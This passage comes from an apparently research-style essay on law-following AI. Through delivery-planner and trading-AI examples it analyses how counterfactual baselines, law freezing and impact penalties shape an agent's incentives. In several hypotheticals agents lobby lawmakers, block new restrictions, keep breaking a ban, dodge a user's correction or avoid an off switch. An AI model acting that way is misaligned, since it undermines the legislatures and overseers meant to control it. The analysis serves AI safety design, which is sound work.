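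Even this comparison wouldn't show how much the planner changed the law through its ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects of routine tasks, though it doesn't compare agents before and after removing an incentive. Eleven language models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. In one task, the model was asked to answer a customer's email about an outage, and it failed if it also commented on a related internal ticket without permission. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these failures came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On clear requests, models still made unauthorised changes in 4.1 per cent of successful runs.

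The rates of side effects varied widely between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so designers can't infer a low rate from good performance. But the benchmark checks only whether the user had permitted each change. A planner that parked two hundred vans in side streets could pass that check, because its user had authorised the parking and the council changed the law.

A more direct test would put ordinary and influence-discounting planners in the same simulated cities and measure both their deliveries and the resulting laws. Some councils would respond to complaints by loosening the ordinance and others by tightening it. The designers could rerun each city with the default routes to find the counterfactual law. The comparison would show whether indifference reduces or increases incidental legal change under each kind of council. It couldn't show how often real councils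 respond in each way, because the designers would have written the simulated councils' responses.

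## Must the AI obey a law passed because of its own conduct?

An AI that ignores its influence on the law can still provoke a new statute. Whether it then obeys that statute depends on the moment from which its designers work out the counterfactual law.

In a hypothetical case, an investment firm uses an AI to sell shares. The AI sells large blocks in the last five minutes of the trading day, which is lawful and earns 10 points a day. A human trader would have spread the sales over the day and earned 7 points, and the designers use that behavior as the default policy. The late sales push down closing prices, which pension funds use to calculate what people receive when they retire. After some of those people lose money, the legislature bans large sales in the last five minutes.

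If the designers ask what the law would be if the AI followed the human trader's policy from today, the ban is still included, because the legislature has already passed it. If they ask what the law would be if the AI had followed that policy since the firm deployed it, there is no ban, because nobody would have lost money. None of the sources found applies this choice to legislation, so these conclusions about the trading AI are inferences from work on rewards, preferences and side effects.

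### Starting again at each decision

Farquhar and colleagues forecast the protected variable from its present state, so their baseline resets at each decision. They criticise context swapping, which moves recommenders between copies of a news site, for lacking this reset. The copies drift apart after the start, and the researchers blame this drift for the method's poor results in settings with many steps.

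With a reset at each decision, the ban binds the trading AI from its next decision. An AI that set its selling plan once a quarter could therefore keep selling late for up to three months after the ban took effect.

The AI loses 3 points a day under the ban, but it had no reason to avoid provoking it. Whether an AI has such a reason depends on how it treats its own later decisions when it plans. Everitt and colleagues study agents whose reward function may change while they work. An agent has a reason to preserve its present function if it expects the change to alter its later actions. It has no such reason if it plans as if all its later actions will serve the present function, and it still switches to the new function once the change happens. The trading AI needs to plan the second way. If it counted the points it would lose by obeying a future ban, it would have a reason to stop the legislature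 from passing one.

Planning this way can make an agent inconsistent. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Similarly, the trading AI might sign a year-long contract that depends on late selling, a few weeks before its own conduct leads to the ban.

Now suppose the ban was already in force when the firm deployed the AI. The AI obeyed it, and its steady selling during the day kept closing prices so calm that the legislature repealed the ban as unnecessary. A baseline that resets at each decision includes the repeal, so the AI starts selling late and closing prices stop being calm. The agent in the ice cream test similarly used a path it had cleared by accident.

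The AI can start planning around a repeal even before the vote. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. If the baseline resets while the vase is falling, the broken vase counts as something that would have happened anyway. Likewise, once the AI's conduct has made a vote for repeal likely, the repeal becomes part of the AI's baseline.

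Small changes can also add up. Suppose regulators cap late sales and raise the cap by 1 per cent each quarter to match what the AI's trading has made normal. Regulators measure each increase from the latest cap, so no single decision seems to change much, but after ten years the cap is 49 per cent higher.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with human preferences. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Once he believes them, he wants more. Retraining the AI on Bob's new wishes wouldn't necessarily undo the influence, because he might ask for it to continue. A legislature that had grown used to late selling might likewise vote to keep it.

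### Fixing the start at deployment

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if nobody would have made that update had the agent followed its safe policy from the start. The ban on late selling is such an update, so the trading AI would treat late selling as lawful and keep doing it, breaking the law every day.

The AI would also misjudge the market. In Farquhar and colleagues' model, the law affects the rest of the world, so an AI that plans under the counterfactual law predicts that rival firms are selling late too and that the exchange will accept its orders. In fact, the rivals obey the ban, and the exchange may reject the orders.

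When the AI's conduct leads to a repeal, fixing the counterfactual's start at deployment works better. The repeal doesn't happen in that counterfactual, so the AI keeps obeying the old ban. The firm loses 3 points a day, but this protects the people who are about to retire.

| Start of the baseline | The AI's conduct led to a ban | The AI's conduct led to a repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision | It stops selling late | It starts selling late |
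| Deployment | It keeps selling late, in breach of the ban | It keeps to the repealed ban |

For a law-following AI, breaching the ban is the worst of these four results. Legislatures often regulate a technology after seeing what it does, and a baseline fixed at deployment exempts the AI from those laws. A statute passed after an incident like the Medicare breach might not bind the agents that prompted it. If a legislature regrets a repeal, it can restore the ban, and an AI that resets its baseline at each decision will obey. But passing a new law won't correct an AI that ignores every law passed in response to its own conduct.

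The estimate also becomes harder every year, because the designers have to reconstruct a longer history that never happened. Kolt expects law and AI agents to keep reshaping each other. If he is right, the law of a world without the AI's influence will differ more and more from the law that courts enforce.

Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless recommend running the baseline from the start. In one of their examples, an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline resets at each step, the agent has no reason to close the door once it is outside. But they use the baseline to measure side effects, while an influence-discounting design uses it to choose which law the AI follows. Designers could measure an AI's effect on the law starting at deployment and still have the AI obey the law in force today.

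As a safeguard for their own design, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the user keep the power to switch the agent from the counterfactual reward function to the current one. The agent plans as if this won't happen, so it has no reason to resist. The investment firm could keep a similar switch and use it when the legislature passes the ban. But somebody would then have to notice each new statute that the AI was ignoring, and the law would no longer update the AI's conduct automatically. Kolt and colleagues count that automatic updating among the law's advantages.

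### Obeying both laws

An obvious fix is to have the AI obey both the actual law and the law as it would have been if the AI had followed the default policy since deployment. The trading AI would then stop selling late if the legislature banned it, and would keep obeying a ban that the legislature had repealed because of the AI's conduct.

Let $L$ be the actual law and $\bar L$ the counterfactual one. As before, $A(L)$ is the set of actions that $L$ permits, and $u(a)$ is the score for action $a$. The best result open to the AI is

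$$V(L) = \max_{a \in A(L)\cap A(\bar L)} u(a).$$

The AI can't change $\bar L$. If it loosens the actual law beyond what $\bar L$ permits, it gains nothing, because it still has to obey $\bar L$. But a stricter actual law can forbid actions that $\bar L$ permits, and the AI then loses points. It therefore has a reason to block new restrictions.

For example, late selling might earn the AI 3 extra points on each of 250 upcoming trading days, with a 0.4 chance that the legislature bans it before those days begin. A lobbying campaign would use up 100 points and cut that chance to 0.1. On average it would save $0.3 \times 3 \times 250 = 225$ points, so the AI lobbies. The AI could also make a ban less likely by selling late less often, which most people would welcome, but it would choose this only if it used up fewer points than lobbying.

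This incentive is narrower than an ordinary AI's. If the legislature would have passed the ban even under the default policy, $\bar L$ already forbids late selling, and the AI gains nothing by blocking the actual ban. It has a reason to block only restrictions that wouldn't have passed without its conduct. Unfortunately, these are the laws a legislature would pass in response to harm the AI had caused.

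The incentive arises because the AI predicts how the actual law will affect its future score. Designers could instead apply both the actual law and the law as it would have developed since deployment without the AI's influence, but only to the action the AI is about to take. The AI would forecast later restrictions as though that action had no effect on them. It would still have to obey a new ban at its next decision, it would gain nothing from an accidental repeal, and its action could not change its forecast score by changing the law. None of the sources found tests this combination. Designers would still need to estimate how the law would have developed, and the AI would still have no reason to avoid changing the law by accident.

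Obeying both laws may also be impossible. The legislature might, for example, respond to the losses by requiring firms to publish their clients' past orders, which the earlier law kept confidential.

Designers who aren't sure what the counterfactual law would be might have the trading AI obey every plausible version of it. The AI could then do very little, and doing nothing isn't always legal. Carroll and colleagues examine a similarly cautious rule for human preferences. The AI may follow a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. They compare eight objectives for an AI that can influence people's preferences and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

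### A thousand copies

So far only one firm has used the trading AI. Suppose instead that a thousand firms each run a copy, and that each copy's late selling has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a scandal that leads to a ban. The chance that the fleet causes a ban is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If one copy switched to the default policy, the chance of a ban would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points. When a copy discounts only its own influence, its baseline still includes the effects of the other 999 copies, so a ban is almost as likely in that baseline as in the real world.

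Let $a_i$ be what copy $i$ does, $\bar a_i$ its default, and $a_{-i}$ what the other copies do. Discounting one copy means using the law $L(\bar a_i, a_{-i})$, while discounting the whole fleet means using $L(\bar a_1, \ldots, \bar a_{1000})$. The copies' separate effects don't add up to the fleet's effect. In this example the thousand separate effects total only 37 percentage points, although the fleet raises the chance of a ban by 63 points. If the legislature acted only once 600 copies were selling late, each copy's separate effect would be zero, yet the fleet would be certain to cause the ban.

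A single copy still has no reason to lobby, since it ignores the effects of its own lobbying. But developers choose between versions of a model, and every copy runs the version they choose. Suppose they try two versions at a thousand firms each, and one version's habits happen to get the rules loosened. That version will earn more, so the developers may keep it. Discounting each copy's own influence would hardly reduce that version's advantage, because each copy would still benefit from what the other 999 had done.

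Discounting the whole fleet's influence would remove that advantage, but with a baseline fixed at deployment it would also make the AI less obedient. A copy that discounts only its own influence obeys the ban, because the other copies would almost certainly have provoked it anyway. If the designers instead set all thousand copies to the default policy in the baseline, the baseline contains no ban, so every copy keeps selling late. If the designers reset the baseline at each decision, the copies obey a ban that the legislature has already passed, whether they discount their own influence or the whole fleet's.

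| Whose influence the design discounts | What the designers must estimate | Whose influence stays in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | How lawmakers would respond if one firm sold its shares differently | All the other copies |
| One model | How many copies are running, what each one does, and how markets and lawmakers would respond if all of them followed the default | The developer's other models, and rival developers' models |
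| One developer | The same for all its models, and perhaps for the company's own lobbying | Rival developers' models |

The effect of discounting one copy is the easiest to estimate, because the rest of the world stays as it is. Discounting a whole model requires information that the developer may not have, since investment firms keep their trading secret. If the model is openly available, the developer may not know who is running it, and people may have modified their copies. Deciding what counts as one AI agent is a similar problem in law. Kolt cites *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, on how to tell agents apart when assigning liability.

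If most agents share a few underlying models, as Kolt expects, that is a reason to discount the influence of at least a whole model, not just one agent. Developers can also change a whole model at once, since retraining it alters what every copy does. But rival models may discover late selling independently, and discounting one developer's influence would leave their effects in the baseline. Discounting the influence of all AI systems would remove those effects too, but the designers would then have to estimate what the law would be in a world without AI.

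They would also have to decide whether a new version of a model counts as the same model. If it doesn't, a baseline fixed at deployment resets with every release. The new version would obey a ban that the old one provoked, but it could also take advantage of any repeal that the old one caused. A developer that released a new version every few months would get nearly the same results as one that reset the baseline at each decision.

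## Does freezing the law the AI follows close the gap?

It is difficult to estimate what the law would be without an AI's influence, and it gets harder the longer the AI runs. Current-law freezing avoids the estimate by binding the AI to the law as of a fixed date, whatever a legislature enacts later. Suppose the delivery company froze the law its planner follows on 1 January, and the council opened the shopping streets to early vans in March. The planner would still keep off those streets until ten, so it would have no reason to lobby for access it couldn't use. But it would still choose dawn parking, so freezing doesn't close the gap.

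### Judging the future by today's rules

Reinforcement learning has a closely related method, current-reward-function optimisation. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the function that computes their reward. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects at each later moment from whatever function is then in force. Schmidhuber's agent simulates the future and scores all of it with the function in force now, at moment $k$:

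$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at moment $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force then, and $m$ is the last moment. Changing a later reward function can't directly raise the second sum, because no later function appears in it. If we replace the reward function with the law, the planner scores next year's deliveries under today's ordinance.

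Schmidhuber's agent freezes only its forecasts, and it adopts a new reward function as soon as one is in force. An AI under current-law freezing keeps following the old law until its designers release it. But while the freeze lasts, each scores all its plans by one fixed standard.

Farquhar and colleagues classify current-reward-function optimisation as a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline, which assumes that the protected variable stays as it is. A planner that freezes the law in its forecasts therefore has an influence-discounting design. Like the earlier planner, it ignores how its plans actually affect the law.

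In the example with three plans, the discounting planner subtracted 9.8 points from each plan because it assumed a small chance that the council would loosen the ordinance anyway. With the law frozen, it subtracts the full 10, so dawn parking scores 90, the dispatcher's routes 88 and lobbying 85. The planner again picks dawn parking, which leads by 2 points and has a 0.30 chance of changing the ordinance.

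Carroll and colleagues find a similar gap in AI systems that judge everything by a person's initial preferences. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that serves this original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate being a poet. The plan that scores best by his original preferences changes his mind as a side effect, just as the most productive delivery routes lead to the new ordinance.

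### Other people still follow the new law

An ordinance governs rival drivers and traffic wardens as well as the planner, unlike the reward functions that Everitt and colleagues study. Freezing only the rules that the planner obeys can therefore leave it with a reason to lobby.

Suppose the planner keeps to the frozen ordinance but correctly predicts that its rivals will obey the real one. A new rule that kept rival vans out of the loading bays would save the planner 8 points. Campaigning for the rule would lower its score by 3 points but raise the chance of the rule from 0.1 to 0.6, which is worth 4 points on average, so the planner campaigns. Freezing stops changes in the law from affecting the planner's score through its own compliance, but they still affect it through the rivals' behaviour.

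The wardens create a similar problem. If the council bans vans from the side streets, the wardens will tow the planner's vans even if the planner is following an earlier version of the law. A planner that foresees the towing has a reason to stop the council from passing the ban.

To remove these incentives, the designers have to freeze the law everywhere in the planner's forecasts. The planner would then expect its rivals and the wardens to behave as though no law had changed. That protects the council from lobbying, but the planner's predictions become less accurate with every amendment.

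### Easy to check, but soon out of date

Freezing the law is much simpler than simulating a city without the planner. Farquhar and colleagues say a fixed baseline works if designers can record the protected variable's starting value and expect it to change relatively little. Legislation is easy to record because designers can store a dated copy of the statutes. An auditor can then compare the planner's conduct with that copy without asking how the council would have voted if the planner had not been there.

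A freeze also makes testing easier. Kolt and colleagues note that as the law changes, developers will have to update both the legal materials they use to align AI systems and the tests they use to check those systems. Under a freeze, the same tests would stay valid until the designers adopted a new cutoff date.

However, a language model won't reliably apply the law as it stood on a chosen date by itself. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on German statutes that had changed over time in *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 it would have needed a handwritten signature. On 115 questions about changes made after the models' training data ended, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome 40 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 24 per cent. Neither gave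 any answers with fully correct reasoning. Newer models have replaced both, but any model that relies only on its training data has the same problem with later laws.

These models had in effect frozen the law at the end of their training, though nobody had chosen that date for legal reasons. Their answers also rarely included a warning that the information might be old. A deliberate freeze would produce the same wrong answers about current law, but the designers would know the date.

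Prior and colleagues also tested whether models can apply an older rule when a newer one exists, which a deliberate freeze requires. In one question, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful until August 2017, when a new rule gave the police this power. Three newer models, working from memory, reached fully correct outcomes on 35 to 50 per cent of such questions.

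The researchers then gave the models a database of dated statutes and a filter that removed every version not in force on the relevant day. On the questions about recent changes, fully correct outcomes rose to between 83 and 87 per cent, compared with 47 and 63 per cent when the models searched the web. On the questions about older law, the database helped all three models, though the weakest still reached only 44 to 50 per cent. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the filter. A company could freeze the law for its planner in the same way, using one date for every question.

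Other tests support using an explicit date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) asked models to recite Chinese statutes from 13 sets of amendments between 2000 and 2025. They did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models often applied newer provisions to cases that older ones governed, and that simple hints about which version applies improved accuracy substantially. The evidence that models favour newer law is mixed, since Prior and colleagues found a significant advantage for recent questions only when models searched the web.

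Court rulings are harder to freeze than statutes. If the planner's frozen ordinance bans "stopping" and a court later rules that idling at a kerb counts as stopping, the designers have to choose whether to let the planner read the ruling. If they do, the law it follows is no longer fully frozen, and its own conduct may have helped produce the ruling. If they don't, the planner has to work out how judges on the freeze date would have decided a case none of them had heard.

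Freezing also prevents sensible preparation for changes in the law. Suppose the council announces in June that the shopping streets will open early from January, for reasons unrelated to the planner. A planner with frozen law would still sign a year's lease on a depot that is useful only under the old ordinance, while one that forecasts the counterfactual law would avoid it. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents that plan for several possible future reward functions may also take more care to avoid side effects, a possible benefit that freezing gives up.

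### Planning for the day the rules change

Designers will eventually want to update a frozen AI. As with the trading AI, its behaviour before then depends on whether it takes the update into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation "TI-considering" if it takes such updates into account and "TI-ignoring" if it doesn't. "TI" stands for time-inconsistency, which here means that an agent undoes its earlier work after its objective changes.

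In one version of their grid, the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, because a correction would make its later actions score lower under its current reward function. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The same difference appears if the delivery company promises to update its planner to follow any amended ordinance. Once the council opened the shopping streets, the planner would start using them early, which would breach today's ordinance. Suppose those future breaches would lower a plan's score by 10 points under today's ordinance. A planner that takes the update into account subtracts 10 times the chance of an amendment from each plan's frozen-law score.

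| Plan | Chance of amendment | Score if it ignores the update | Score if it expects the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dawn parking | 0.30 | 90 | 87 |
| B: dispatcher's routes | 0.02 | 88 | 87.8 |
| C: lobbying | 0.95 | 85 | 75.5 |

The planner that expects the update chooses the dispatcher's routes, so in this example it avoids the incidental legal change. But it also has a reason to fight amendments that other people want. If shopkeepers had persuaded most of the council and the amendment had a 0.6 chance of passing, a campaign that cut the chance to 0.1 would save the planner 5 points on average. The planner would run the campaign if doing so lost it fewer than 5 points. It could have a similar reason to fight a stricter ordinance, which would stop it from making deliveries that today's law allows.

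Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the variants depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For law, allowing change matters more, because a planner that defends today's ordinance against the council undermines the body that is supposed to control it. If the designers freeze the law throughout the planner's forecasts, a planner that ignores the update has no such reason to interfere and chooses dawn parking instead.

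Designers could also get the wrong variant without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes, while some versions of a similar algorithm called SARSA may take them into account. SARSA estimates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available next action. The choice of training method could therefore affect whether an AI resists new laws.

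### Refreezing at intervals

A company could freeze the law its planner follows for a year at a time, updating it every January. The planner would have no reason to seek a looser ordinance for its own use as long as it scored the whole of every plan under the current version. If it scored next year's deliveries under next year's version, it would have a reason to lobby before January.

Each new copy includes whatever legal changes the AI has caused since the last one. If dawn parking led the council to open the shopping streets in March, the planner would start using them early the following January. A longer interval between copies delays this benefit but doesn't prevent it.

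Longer intervals between updates can do more to slow changes that build on one another. In the earlier trading example, regulators raised a cap on late sales by 1 per cent each quarter to match what the AI's trading had made normal. If the designers refroze the law only once a year, the AI would sell up to the old cap all year. Regulators would raise the cap once, then see no further growth in late sales until the AI received its new copy of the law.

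| Time between copies | Average age of the AI's law | Rise in the cap after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | About six weeks | 49% |
| One year | Six months | 10% |
| Five years | Two and a half years | 2% |

These figures assume that nobody else's trading pushes the cap up. They also leave out the harm that outdated law can do. If the legislature banned late selling because of the conduct of an AI with a five-year freeze, that AI might break the ban for almost five years. An emergency update would shorten that period, but someone would have to decide which new laws were urgent.

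The designers could compare the old and new copies each January and leave out any change the AI caused. But to identify those changes, they would have to estimate what the law would have been without the AI's influence, which freezing was supposed to make unnecessary. They would also be choosing which of a legislature's laws their product obeys.

### Freezing a narrow core

Freezing is easiest to defend if it covers only a few basic prohibitions, such as those against murder, fraud and bribery. These belong to the core criminal law that *Law-Following AI* puts first, and they change slowly, which suits a fixed baseline. The AI would obey all current law and would keep following the frozen prohibitions even if a later law relaxed them.

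Freezing the law the AI follows would offer some protection against people who wanted to misuse the AI by changing the law. *Law-Following AI* warns that agents that rigorously obey an autocracy's laws could become tools of repression, and that a single judge might change how every law-following agent interprets a rule. If a government legalised killing its opponents, an agent with a frozen prohibition on murder would still refuse to take part.

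The drawback is that the agent will sometimes refuse to do what a legitimate legislature has allowed. If designers had included the German rule on blood samples in a core frozen in 2016, a police agent would still be asking judges for orders that the police no longer need. That would waste time but wouldn't break current law. The conflict would be more serious if a new law required something the core forbade, so designers should include only prohibitions that no acceptable law would require an agent to break.

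Basic tort law fits this approach less well, although *Law-Following AI* also counts it as foundational. Much of it depends on what courts consider reasonable care, and that changes with people's habits and technology. Freezing the words "reasonable care" wouldn't settle what they mean for operating a van with sensors invented after the freeze date.

Freezing a core set of laws does little to prevent incidental legal change, because the laws best suited to freezing are among the hardest to change by accident. The law against murder, for example, is unlikely to change because of an AI's routine choices, such as parking at dawn. An AI can much more easily change parking ordinances, agency guidance and enforcement practices through its ordinary work, but these change too often for designers to freeze them safely.

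## Would a penalty for changing the law close the gap?

The delivery planner chooses dawn parking whether its designers freeze the law or use a counterfactual one, because changing the ordinance doesn't lower its score. An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's score in proportion to how far the AI changes something from a baseline. A penalty on legal change would give the planner a reason not to provoke the council, whether or not the new ordinance would help it.

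If the designers keep the influence-discounting design and add such a penalty, the score of plan $a$ becomes

$$\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},\,a}-w\,\lvert p_a-p_{\bar a}\rvert .$$

The first term is the plan's score under the counterfactual law. The chance that the council amends the ordinance is $p_a$ under plan $a$ and $p_{\bar a}$ under the default, which is the dispatcher's routes. The weight $w$ is the number of points the planner would lose for making an otherwise impossible amendment certain. With a weight of 10, the three plans score as follows:

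| Plan | Discounted score | Added chance of amendment | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dawn parking | 90.2 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 87.4 |
| B: dispatcher's routes | 88.2 | 0 | 0 | 88.2 |
| C: lobbying | 85.2 | 0.93 | 9.3 | 75.9 |

The planner now chooses the dispatcher's routes, so in this example the penalty closes the gap. Without the penalty, dawn parking was 2 points ahead. It adds 0.28 to the chance of an amendment, so the penalty's weight has to exceed $2/0.28$, or about 7.14. At a weight of 7, dawn parking would still win by 0.04 points.

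The penalty also works when the council is likely to respond with a stricter ordinance. In that example, dawn parking scored 99.6 points without the penalty, and the dispatcher's routes scored 97.6. A penalty with a weight of 10 lowers dawn parking's score to 96.8, so the planner returns to the dispatcher's routes.

A penalised planner may also find a compromise. Suppose each van in the side streets adds 0.01 points, but a hundred vans add only a quarter as much to the chance of an amendment as two hundred do. The planner's best choice is then 71 vans, which raise the chance by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 28 for two hundred vans.

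### How researchers have penalised side effects

AI researchers designed impact penalties for side effects in general, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room, so applying them to law is an inference.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers have to choose both a baseline and a way to measure distance from it. Some earlier methods measured only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so they gave any irreversible action the maximum penalty. An agent would therefore get the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

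Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it becomes to reach other states of the world. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability in the current state $s_t$ compared with the baseline state $s'_t$, over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

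$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

In one test, an agent on a small grid had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. The agent always took the shortest route with the older measure, but took the longer one with relative reachability, because a box stuck in a corner puts many more states out of reach.

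Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in what the agent could achieve. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. For each function $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best by that function. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

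$$\sum_{i}\big\lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big\rvert .$$

The designers divide this sum by a scaling factor and multiply the result by a weight. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because an agent that avoids a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, using randomly generated auxiliary functions. The agent had to do its task without:

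- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling its own off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
- holding up a pallet on its way to someone

The full version of the method passed all five tests, while an ordinary Q-learning agent failed the tests with the crate, the person and the switch. In the crate test, side effects returned when the penalty's weight was small, and the agent never finished the task when the weight was above 1.

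The future-tasks method starts from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want to use the same environment for something else later. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward in 2020 for staying able to do other tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^{*}(s).$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i^{*}(s)$ is higher if the agent could complete that task faster from state $s$. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight given to later tasks, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and smaller before then. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

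In this simple form, the method can make the agent take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because some later task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a later task only if the reference agent could also complete it. In their grid tests, this version avoided both side effects and this kind of interference. A simpler reward for keeping actions reversible failed whenever the task required an irreversible step.

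*Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-tasks reward as based on the agent's "own ability to complete possible future tasks". That ability would be a poor guide to legal change. If the council opened the shopping streets to early vans, the planner could still do everything it could before, but shoppers and residents might be worse off. To penalise legal change properly, the designers would have to measure how it affects other people.

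### Setting the weight

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. More recent work adjusts the weight automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary reward functions with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty $\Delta$ is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. After each decision $t$, the weight changes by a simple rule:

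$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after the decision, $\alpha$ is the average harm the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises after a harmful decision and falls slightly after a harmless one.

The penalty was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. A language model rated the possible moves, and five weaker models each checked them for one ethical problem, such as dishonesty. In one game, the stronger model had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average reward of 54 without the penalty. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate fell to 10.9 per cent and the reward to 49. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward was 39.5, not much more than the 35 it earned by always choosing the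 safest move.

Overman and Bayati also derive the weight at which an agent gives up an action and returns to its default. It is the action's lead in score divided by its penalty before weighting:

$$\frac{U(a)-U(a_0)}{\Delta(a)}.$$

For dawn parking this is $2/0.28$, the same 7.14 as before.

Automatic adjustment would suit law less well than games. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophic events, because it controls a long-run average. A council may amend its parking ordinance only once every few years, so the weight would hardly adjust before the planner had changed the law. The method works with delayed feedback if the delay has a known limit, but a longer delay weakens its guarantee over short periods. The designers could instead adjust the weight after each complaint, but the planner might then try to reduce complaints without reducing the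 harm.

They also have to keep rewarding deliveries. *RLVP* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, using a penalty alone with no reward for results, as the "inaction trap". When the experimenters trained agents this way, task success fell to zero in every run.

### A new reason to control the law

The penalty closes the gap by making the planner's score depend on the actual law again. The planner's action can influence the ordinance, and the ordinance determines the penalty, so the planner regains an instrumental control incentive over the law.

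The planner's incentive to influence the law now depends on the penalty's baseline. If the baseline is today's ordinance, the planner loses points for every amendment, including those that other people want. With a penalty weight of 10, it would gain 5 points by cutting the shopkeepers' chance of an amendment from 0.6 to 0.1, as it did when it expected an update to its frozen law.

Researchers call this interference, or "clinginess". Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 in a simulated sushi restaurant on a grid. A conveyor belt carried a dish towards a customer, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. But when the baseline was the starting state, both relative reachability and attainable utility penalties made the agent take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have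 been irreversible.

The usual remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened under a default policy. This worked in the restaurant because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It also works for the shopkeepers' amendment, which has the same 0.6 chance of passing under the dispatcher's routes, so the planner loses nothing by leaving the shopkeepers alone. If the planner cut that chance to 0.1, it would lose 5 points for preventing a change.

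Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that a penalty creates an interference incentive if an agent with no task could score better by departing from the default than by following it. The planner's penalty doesn't create one, because it is zero under the dispatcher's routes and is never negative. Designers can therefore avoid clinginess if they can estimate what would have happened without the planner, but freezing was meant to avoid the need for that estimate.

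Doing nothing can be a bad default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against inaction wouldn't discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. A planner that abandoned its vans in the street would also provoke the council, so dawn parking would look harmless by comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, which measures an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands decisions to a human. Using the dispatcher's routes as the default applies much the same idea to legal change.

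### Undoing one change with another

A penalty can create a different problem, which researchers call offsetting, if its default is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start of the task. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earned points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counted as a departure from the default. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back.

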